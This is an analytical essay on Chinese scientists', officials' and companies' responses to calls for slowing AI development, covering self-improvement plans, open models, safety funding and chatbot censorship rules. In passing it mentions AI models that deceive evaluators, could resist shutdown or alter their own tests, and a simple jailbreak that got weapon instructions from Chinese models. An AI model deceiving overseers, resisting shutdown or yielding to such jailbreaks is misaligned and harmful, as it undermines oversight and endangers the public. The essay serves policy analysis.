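The *Qiushi* essay warned of an intelligence explosion but did not call for slower AI development. Others have done so three times since 2023: in an open letter, in a statement on superintelligence, and in an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Senior Chinese scientists signed the letter and the statement. Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and most of the Chinese experts and officials who answered him in public rejected his proposal.

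### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to stop. Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi signed the letter.

*Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, a South China Morning Post article, includes interviews with less prominent signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong, whose reasons varied. One thought people had only a couple of years before AI outgrew their expectations, and said they couldn't simply pray that a stronger machine would have compassion for them. Another was worried about jobs and wanted companies to coordinate their work on large models, though he didn't agree with everything in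 the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, was thinking about coursework. In a pause roughly like the one the letter proposed for the whole industry, his university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy.

No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. Huang still called the letter a success two years later, although by then he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing development.

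Chinese researchers had very little to lose by signing the March 2023 call for a six-month pause. No Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so a pause would have stopped the American leaders and given Chinese laboratories six months to catch up. The signatories may have been sincere, but their signatures are poor evidence of how they would respond to a limit that also held China back.

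### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed it.

The prohibition has no end date, but it doesn't apply to existing models, so a company could support it and keep working. The signatories didn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how a developer could tell that its next training run might produce a superintelligence.

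Zeng made the case for caution at greater length in an interview with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. The excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) date from February 2026. Zeng regards AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses, and superintelligence as a life-like entity with its own consciousness. He says people hope that a superintelligence will be "super-altruistic", but it could turn out to be "super-malevolent". Even a small difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because its abilities would amplify the difference.

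He accepts that developers can handle familiar problems, such as leaks of private data, by attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again. He doubts this will work for superintelligence and expects RLHF to fail too. He therefore wants safety to take priority from the start, even if safeguards make a model less capable.

The distinction between AGI and superintelligence is politically useful because it allows a Chinese scientist to support the national effort to build AGI while opposing a rush to superintelligence. It is technically weaker, because an AGI tool that can do AI research may build the life-like superintelligence, and a country that had prohibited only superintelligence would have to notice in time to stop it. The argument about small differences in goals also doesn't require consciousness, so it would apply to a very capable program whose only goal was to close complaints.

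Zeng's best argument is that one country could build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for all of humanity requires countries to work together. He concludes that countries with advanced AI, which include China as well as the United States, have a greater duty to prevent reckless development while there are no rules.

Near the end of the interview, the scientist says "It is better to slow down a bit", which is much milder than calling for a prohibition. Still, the interview shows that in early 2026 a scientist could recommend slower development in the official press. Seven months later, an American chief executive made the same recommendation, and it became much harder to separate from the rivalry between the two countries.

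### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He wanted American developers to slow down together so that safeguards could keep up, and wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

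Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

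Amodei believes that democracies must keep a lead in a technology that could greatly increase national power. When a writer for ChinaTalk explained this to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years, the acquaintance was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing more to it. The writer argues that political analysts in Beijing look for the real motive in American balance sheets and polls, and so tend to miss how sincerely some Americans hold such beliefs. Chinese engineers had thought that their American colleagues shared their hopes for technology, and are now angry to find that some of those colleagues see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

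Speaking to WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it the best chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" This problem had already come up in 2024, when the two governments held talks in Switzerland. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and soon turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the U.S. national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

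### How academics replied

Several senior academics responded to the September essay, and to new essays by Amodei and Altman, at a forum on 2 December 2026 that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Amodei and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Amodei now wanted laws that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

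Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, was the bluntest, saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). But he did want restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gao's exception covers more than it appears to. He and his co-authors had warned of such systems in 2021, and a speed limit on self-improvement would restrict many of them. Gao and Amodei seem to disagree more about how early to act than about which machines are dangerous.

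Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, raised a problem with Gao's rule. According to The Free Press Journal, he warned that developers of the most advanced systems might not know in advance that a model was about to exceed its limits. If he is right, a regulator who restricts only dangerous systems may identify them too late. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, Xue thinks self-improvement has already begun in the industry, but he would rather continuously monitor how models behave than slow development.

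Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for compulsory reporting of incidents.

The comparison with aviation is a good one, but it supports Gong's argument less than he thinks. Regulators must certify a new aircraft before it can carry paying passengers, which often takes years. They can also ground aircraft already in service, and in March 2019 China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash. Under similar rules, some AI models would reach the public much later than they do now, and market forces would not decide when.

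Other scientists emphasised caution without asking for a slowdown. At a forum in Shanghai that autumn, He Jifeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that trustworthiness must be part of research and development throughout, and recommended formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program behaves as its designers specified. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) also quotes Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, who thinks that repairing faults after they appear is becoming inadequate, because each more capable model may bring new ones and some models can already carry out attacks by themselves. His company sells safety services, so he has a reason to say this. But if he is right, a developer has to finish some safety work before building its next model, which may delay that model.

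### Officials, newspapers and companies

The state press focused more on Amodei's motives. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that a *Global Times* editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper argued that excluding China from global innovation would make loss of control over AI more likely, and didn't deny that such a loss was possible.

*China Daily* accused the American companies of trying to hold back China, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's complaint that the proposal was like a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The *China Daily* article also recommended that China and the United States cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

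Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is reasonable to ask what the company stood to gain from the warning. But the warning could be true even if Anthropic profited from it, and Chinese developers also have a financial interest in dismissing it. Whether Amodei was right about the danger matters more than why he wrote the essay, but the newspapers rarely examined that question.

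Some Chinese experts argue in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who refuse to do so are both trying to contain China. This accusation is almost impossible to refute, because if both positions prove the same intention, nothing an American proposes could count against it.

The Chinese and US governments both refused to slow AI development, and each blamed the other. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day, partly because it might allow China to overtake the United States.

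Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", but he acknowledged the need for balance (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

The angriest reply came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek who writes kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on chips. In a personal blog post of 13 September, he predicted that AI would write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He thought society might then move towards communism, with abundance for everyone, or towards something like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies own nearly everything. He feared the second outcome if Anthropic kept control of the best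 AI, and compared that to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk called the comparison abhorrent. Commenters on Chinese technology sites mostly supported him, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

Liu also explained why he keeps doing work that will probably end his career. If he stopped, he wrote, other companies would build the same systems and his job would disappear anyway. This is a good reason for one engineer not to stop alone, but it supports everyone stopping together equally well. A coordinated slowdown is meant to solve this problem, but Liu doesn't trust the people who proposed one.

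### Do Chinese laboratories lag too far behind?

Like Xu, researchers at several Chinese laboratories said that Chinese developers were too far behind to worry, telling Mint (2026) that they trailed the Americans by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested to Mint that staff at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster.

This is a strange reason for China to speed up. Chinese researchers don't need to build more advanced systems to find out whether the reported dangers exist. They can study the attack on Hugging Face without repeating it, and they already have some evidence of their own. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". A lag of a few months also means that Chinese laboratories will meet the same dangers a few months later. At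 a meeting in November 2026, Zhang Ya-Qin pointed out that the technical lead can change hands within three to six months, OhmyNews reported.

A better version of the argument is that whoever is ahead should slow down first, since they will reach any danger first. Americans reply that a leader who slows down alone will lose the lead. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, has often heard them reason that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

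If the United States is ahead of China, it can slow down for a while without losing its lead, but not for very long. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale of capability, the best Chinese model scores 90, and both improve by 20 points a year. China is then six months behind. If the United States halves its speed and China doesn't, the gap shrinks by 10 points a year and China catches up after one year.

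This assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, which is doubtful. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, says Chinese teams are very good at improving on an idea once somebody has shown it works, but he thinks too few of them take risks on untested ideas. If he is right, Chinese laboratories would also slow down if American ones stopped showing them what was possible. Reliance on distillation would have a similar effect, because a developer can't copy the answers of a model that doesn't exist yet.

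The argument can also fail in the other direction, because a dangerous capability in one country can give the other a reason to build it too. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match it. By August 2026, Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, said it had matched Mythos.

### Would a slowdown preserve America's lead?

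Chinese critics have a stronger case when they object that a slowdown would preserve the present order. Amodei openly wants China to stay behind, so they don't need to assume a hidden motive. The strength of their objection depends on the kind of limit proposed.

In the same invented example, suppose both countries agree to stop at 110 points. The United States reaches the limit in six months and China reaches it in a year. They are then equal, and China has lost nothing by agreeing. Suppose instead both agree to halve their speed. The gap remains 10 points, but China's lag doubles from six months to a year.

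A cap on AI capability therefore helps the country that is behind, while a limit on the pace of development keeps it behind for longer. The 2023 letter proposed a temporary cap at the level of GPT-4, and the 2025 statement would set one below superintelligence. This may be part of why Chinese scientists found both easier to sign. Amodei proposed a slower pace, along with chip restrictions that would slow China further.

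Beijing would not automatically accept a ceiling, because it would have to trust the United States to stop at 110 points, and neither government can reliably check what the other is training. But critics who object to American dominance are objecting to a particular bargain, and one possible response is to offer a better one. Washington might, for example, relax some export controls in return for limits that inspectors could verify on both sides. Amodei would presumably object that more chips would help China break the agreement, and the critics have not answered that objection.

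Some Westerners doubt that the lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in one kind of model would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. He also sees a contradiction in assuming that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those things.

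### Do open models spread power?

Liu's remedy for domination by a few companies is to give everyone the best AI, openly and cheaply. He says this is why he joined DeepSeek and has stayed. Huang argued similarly in 2023 that no single institution should monopolise large models.

The policy has also become useful to the state. Kendra Schaefer told the Trivium China Podcast that open weights have become a geopolitical position for China. Developers on Hugging Face who adapt an existing model now start from a Chinese one roughly 70 per cent of the time. A company that builds its products on a Chinese model doesn't depend on Anthropic's prices or Washington's permission.

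Liu is right that open models limit what their original developers can control. If DeepSeek raised its prices or began to censor its service more heavily, users could run the version they had already downloaded. But they would still need the chips to run thousands of copies or to train the next model. The companies with the largest data centres, including those Liu fears, could still gain the most from an open model.

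His comparison with the atomic bomb also weakens his argument. If advanced AI is like a bomb, publishing the design is a bad way to prevent misuse, because it would give the weapon to Hitler as well as to the Allies. Wide access is better than a monopoly if AI is more like electricity, but then the comparison with Hitler no longer makes sense. Real models have some features of both, so a developer might publish most of them and hold back the few that could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a hospital.

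Openness does nothing to solve loss of control and may make it worse, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once strangers have copied it. Many small groups are also no more able to align a superintelligence than one large company is. But closed models leave outsiders dependent on the company's account of what it has found, while university groups such as Yang Yaodong's can examine the weights of open models themselves. Western critics sometimes overlook this advantage.

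China's best models may not always be open. A company that is behind can win customers by giving its model away, but it may prefer to charge for the model once it is ahead. Liu's hope also depends on official permission, which could be withdrawn within a week. Schaefer thinks that a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open releases. She expects, based on the government's conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic, that it would become more closed rather than share what had happened.

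### Self-improvement and the distance of takeoff

Some engineers at China's leading laboratories told Mint that AI is still so immature that an existential threat looks distant. This view may partly reflect the way many Chinese scientists expect AGI to arrive. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, explains that American laboratories mostly expect AI to automate programming and research, then use those skills to build its successor, while many Chinese scientists expect AI to improve through interaction with the physical world.

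Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.AI, has described the Chinese idea as a loop. Developers first build a brain that can handle language and images. They give it a world model to predict the effects of its actions, and then something like hands and feet. The machine acts, learns from the result and acts again. Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen both regard interaction with the physical world as the final stage before AGI. If they are right, there may be more time to prepare, because a robot can't repeat a physical task nearly as fast as a program can test code.

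Qian notices that this theory suits China's circumstances. The country is short of advanced chips and has many factories, so its researchers have reason to prefer a route where factories matter more. The American theory likewise suits a country with plenty of chips. Either theory could still be true, but their convenience is a reason not to make safety depend on one of them.

Chinese laboratories have been automating their own research anyway. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that a system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither organisation used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, so a search for that term alone would not have found either claim.

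In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving systems. On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay appeared, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper sets out five stages of self-improvement, which CNA summarises in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

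In the first stage, an AI carries out improvements that engineers designed. It then chooses how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after its release. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve AI. The researchers count an improvement as recursive only if it lasts beyond one task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't qualify.

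They give no dates, but they find the path to self-improvement clearer in software engineering than in robotics, which counts against the comforting idea that self-improvement must wait for robots. They also want developers to test every update in a verified environment before use. That is a sensible safeguard for the early stages, but it is harder to see how it would work in the last one, where the system is changing the methods of improvement themselves, possibly including the tests.

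Company leaders have become just as open about their plans. In July, Tang Jie of Z.AI told employees that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves. The day after Amodei published his essay, Z.AI announced that it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Yao Shunyu, by then Tencent's chief AI scientist, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In Hong Kong on 7 November, he described a coming stage in which agents make the tools, software and models they need for scientific work.

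Tang also promised to invest billions of dollars in "extreme safety governance", which includes research into how AI makes decisions. He had already shown an interest in safety by signing the Venice statement in 2024. If Z.AI spends the money, it will be doing more than most of the people who answered Amodei have proposed. But Tang announced the investment alongside the self-training system, and he hasn't said publicly whether that system would wait if the safety research fell behind.

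Jacques Thibodeau, an AI safety researcher who writes as jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but don't yet believe in artificial superintelligence (ASI). He suspects that this affects how they think about risk. This is plausible, since someone who imagines that self-improvement will produce something like a tireless employee will worry about jobs and security, but perhaps not about AI taking control.

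The main exception is Alibaba. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that the company has publicly embraced superintelligence as well as AGI. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, has argued that AI will improve itself through contact with the physical world until it surpasses what it learned in training. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also names Wu and Liang as exceptions among company heads, who generally talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. Thibodeau's description fits the companies much better than the academics, since Yao, Zeng and Huang were discussing superintelligence years before these firms announced plans for self-training. Thibodeau thinks opinion in the companies could change quickly. Even if it doesn't, a laboratory can build a self-improving system without believing it will become superintelligent.

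## Money, careers and priorities in China and the West

In China, the people outside a company who study what its self-improving systems might do are usually university professors. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in the country in July 2026 and described the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). He asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The professor said no, and was curious whether Americans did.

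Labenz found no Chinese equivalent of the American non-profits where one donor can support a few people working on an unfashionable idea for years. He thinks nearly the whole Western field began in such non-profits. Yet Chinese safety research has grown quickly without them, so it isn't obvious what their absence prevents.

### What the paper counts include

Most estimates of the field's size come from Concordia AI's database of papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. For its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia counted only research on large general-purpose models and on AI for science. It left out autonomous weapons, work on smaller models, and security topics such as protecting a model's weights from theft. Its count of nearly fifteen papers a month therefore misses many Chinese papers relevant to safety.

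This rule affects some topics more than others. Concordia says it found so little interpretability work partly because interpretability researchers often study small models. The shortage was probably real, but the count makes it look larger than it was.

The number of leading groups is also easy to misread. Concordia listed 13 in October 2023 and 11 the following May, although output had more than doubled. Between the two counts, it began requiring groups to have three frontier papers within about a year. Five groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua were combined into one entry, and four new groups qualified. One of the new groups belonged to ByteDance, and its qualifying researchers worked in the United States, so a "Chinese" group on this list isn't necessarily in China.

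Labenz says the database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, more than ten times the couple a month he gives for 2023. Concordia's own average for April to October 2023 was six a month, which would make the rise eight- to tenfold. AI research as a whole also grew in those years, so even this large increase doesn't show that Chinese researchers were giving safety a larger share of their attention.

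Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. At 50, the Chinese and English-speaking communities would publish about the same number, while at 300 the English-speaking one would publish five or six times as many. The comparison also depends on how one counts joint work. The alignment survey from Peking University had co-authors at Cambridge and two American universities, and could reasonably count for both sides.

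Citation data would be a better measure of influence, but the available figures cover AI research as a whole. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Its share of the influential work on alignment or evaluation could be much larger or smaller.

Chinese and Western researchers do at least study similar subjects. Labenz names a Chinese paper from March 2026 on models that behave well while their internal representations remain indifferent to morality, a concern that closely resembles Western ones. At an event near the World AI Conference, he also saw a presentation on "mixture of experts" models, which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them for each question. The researchers proposed confining dangerous knowledge to particular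 sub-networks, which a developer could switch off or remove. The American company AE Studio had worked on much the same idea with Anthropic. If it works, a developer could publish a model's weights without the parts most useful for making a weapon.

Chinese companies publish much less about safety than Chinese academics do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately.

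Labenz's count is higher, with five of ten Chinese companies publishing safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because he counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases. If a company released forty models and published tests for one, it would count fully in his figure, but only one of its forty releases would count in SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its 3.6 per cent can't show how far behind the Chinese companies are.

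Labenz thinks Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones, but he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference. Anthropic sponsored the episode, which is a reason for caution, though Concordia's risk monitor also found low risk for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Chinese charity and the law

An article in ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle to AI safety in China is material, not ideological. It describes worrying about AI as a potentially well-paid career in San Francisco or London but "more of a hobby" in China. Its writer met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had few ways to earn a living from it outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of jobs.

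One or two of China's billionaires could fund a sizeable AI safety field if they were interested, but Chinese philanthropy is small and works differently from American philanthropy.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Their combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| Charitable donations in 2023 | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share given by companies | 77% | 7% |
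| Share given by individuals | 22% | 67% |

American billionaires have almost four times as much money as Chinese billionaires, but American charities receive about 27 times as much as Chinese charities, so differences in wealth explain only part of the gap.

Distrust of charities explains some of the rest. Chinese charity expanded rapidly after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, and a series of corruption scandals followed. To bring order, the Charity Law of 2016 required charities to register, disclose their finances and accept supervision. It also put charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for schools and hospitals, but it didn't want charities to become an independent source of political ideas. Health received 37 per cent of donations in 2023 and education 25 per cent.

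The other 2016 law, on foreign NGOs, probably matters more for AI safety. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited in the article, found that many Chinese non-profits had received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad. Within a few years of the law, they received the same proportion from Chinese sources.

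Most AI safety philanthropy comes from outside China, but an American foundation can't simply send money to a promising group in Beijing, even if nobody in the Chinese government objects to the research. Concordia AI has found one way to operate under these restrictions. Its employee Kwan Yee Ng describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a social enterprise, or a business with a social purpose.

The ChinaTalk article puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, which is the writer's own estimate. Any such figure depends on what counts as AI safety. A grant for screening synthetic DNA, for example, might be classed as AI safety or as public health. The estimate also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams and what the British government spends on its institute.

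The writer expects the total to pass $1 billion the following year, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public and made more of their staff and investors rich. There is some reason to doubt this, because The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, described a recent increase in its own grants as a one-off surge.

Even the high estimate is small compared with what Chinese donors already give to scientific research, which was roughly $2 billion in 2023, or about a tenth of all Chinese donations. These donors, most of them companies, have enough money to fund a Chinese safety field, but someone would have to persuade them that it was safe to support.

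### What state money supports

Most funding for Chinese safety research therefore comes from the state, through institutions with many other duties. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both train models, and CAICT advises a ministry whose job is to develop industry. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to specialising in safety, with a dedicated programme that produces about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database. But a safety team at such an institution has to compete for money and chips with colleagues who are trying to make models more capable.

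Local governments also fund AI companies, and some of this support depends on political compliance. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* explains that many cities offer rewards or subsidised computing only to companies that have registered their models with the national regulator. To register, a company has to show that its model will handle politically sensitive questions correctly, but not that the model will let people shut it down.

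A small industry has grown up around registration. Posing as a student start-up, the article's writer got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. One promised to finish the paperwork in 15 working days, with a full refund if the regulator rejected it. More serious firms, such as Zhang Bo's RealAI, sell registration services along with adversarial testing and monitoring. RealAI also studies interpretability and loss of control. These services create jobs, though customers will mostly pay to solve problems they already have.

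There are signs of new careers in universities and companies. Labenz attended the July 2026 launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. They want to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. In October, ByteDance's research unit announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports a promise of computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models. Ten jobs, some in California, won't transform a national field, but the promise of computing power is valuable because academics have had to test their ideas on small models.

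### Questions that need independent institutes

Universities can support a great deal of safety research, including speculative work such as Zeng Yi's proposal for humans and AI to revise their values together, which is at least as unconventional as much of the work American non-profits have funded. Researchers have more difficulty studying questions whose answers might embarrass the institution that pays them.

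For example, a researcher might ask whether China should stop trying to build AGI, or how a government could use a well-aligned AI to make itself impossible to remove from power. The second question follows from Andrew Yao's worry about the owners of machines. That question would be very difficult to study properly at a state laboratory, because the state is both the researchers' employer and the most relevant case. An investigation of a serious accident at a state-backed developer would have the same problem.

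Forecasting is difficult too. When Labenz asked the professor about *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends badly, the professor said people didn't read it because it was "too political". Writing a detailed scenario means predicting what governments will do, and Chinese academics have good reason not to publish guesses about how their own leaders would behave in a crisis. This is a serious gap, because any plan for avoiding such a race depends on those guesses.

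State institutions are also more likely to fund a question after officials have accepted that it matters, when there may be less time left to answer it. The ChinaTalk writer became interested in AI safety in 2019, when it still sounded like science fiction and no politician cared about it. Even then, a young Westerner could join a small organisation and spend years on the question, though neither Washington nor any leading laboratory thought it important.

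Western researchers aren't fully independent either. If much of the new money comes from shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers may hesitate to conclude that those companies should stop. But they can look for another donor, which a Chinese researcher who offends the state can't easily do.

### What the surveys asked

The survey results discussed so far don't show whether Chinese researchers worry less about extreme risks than Western ones. The closest evidence comes from the survey of authors at two machine-learning conferences in 2015, in which both Chinese and American researchers estimated the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer among all respondents was 5 per cent. But the separate figures that Hannas and colleagues cite for Chinese and American researchers are about when machines would match people.

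In the 2024 survey of students at two elite Beijing universities, most agreed that AI would do more good than harm. This survey is even less help, because these students are a poor sample of the Chinese public and most of them aren't AI researchers.

The figures by country and the student survey therefore cannot be compared with Western estimates of the probability of extinction or loss of control. A fair comparison would need the same question, similar samples and roughly the same date, because opinion has changed quickly since ChatGPT was released. It would also need careful translation, because a question about whether AI is *anquan* could make respondents think of stolen data.

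### Content control as a kind of safety

Critics of Chinese policy can compare priorities more concretely by looking at what the rules require. Any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings. Applicants submit a safety assessment of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and their models must respond to a long series of sensitive questions. A model must refuse the questions it is meant to, but not too many ordinary ones.

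China Media Project examined the standards behind this process, which took effect in November 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. A set of sample questions, partly written by an organisation involved in drafting the standard, treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and suggests that a work of public art could be terrorism.

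China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts instead. The answer from Alibaba's model suggested some, with a reminder about national unity. All three companies had signed the industry's safety commitments or helped to draft the standard. By China Media Project's count, ten of the seventeen companies that signed the commitments had contributed to the standard, so the word "safety" is unlikely to mean something entirely different in the two documents.

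The institutions involved in censoring chatbots also study loss of control, so their censorship does not rule out concern about agents that escape. TC260, the committee that writes the standards, published a 90-page report on the dangers of autonomous agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260's governance framework discusses models that deceive their evaluators, and CAICT has added loss of control to its tests.

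But the reply doesn't show that the two concerns have equal weight. Chinese developers currently have to control their models' output about Taiwan, but are only encouraged to test whether the models would resist being switched off. A company can't legally launch a service that fails the political tests, whereas the framework imposes no compulsory duties linked to a model's capabilities, according to SemiAnalysis. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that companies spend the vast majority of their compliance time on content.

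In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, China Media Project researchers report that they got instructions for making weapons from DeepSeek and Alibaba models with a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. They tried only a few models, and other developers' models fail such tests too, but their result is still strong evidence that a heavily regulated model can be easy to misuse.

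According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia's first survey found that officials were not using their regulatory tools against frontier risks but could do so later. Regulators already have a register of services, regular contact with companies and the power to delay a release. They used that power in 2023, when some companies held back their models for three to six months while officials wrote the rules. Labenz mentions a draft cybercrime law that would require monitoring for the mass production of malicious code. If that becomes law, regulators would have to use a system built for censorship to monitor a danger that Western researchers also recognise.

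### Why the priorities differ

Some observers attribute the difference to culture. Lily Kuo, in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, reports the view that Chinese culture regards AI as part of nature, while Westerners are used to stories about the apocalypse. Song Bing made a similar claim about Chinese thought. The cultural explanation fits the optimism of the Beijing students and the professor's surprise at the lunchtime conversations.

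However, Yao, Zeng and Huang Tiejun grew up in the same culture and have warned of catastrophe for years. Culture also changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why official documents began to emphasise loss of control within about two years. Labenz looked for a Confucian approach to alignment and found nobody working on one. A professor told him that their generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, because "we're all engineers." That is only one person's opinion, but it is some evidence against the idea that ancient philosophy guides Chinese AI policy.

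Trust in the state better explains the style of regulation. Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Labenz encountered similar confidence about open-weight models. Chinese officials could make cloud companies delete a dangerous one and might find hidden copies by their electricity use. From Beijing's point of view, this makes it reasonable to regulate the services that reach the public and worry less about the models themselves.

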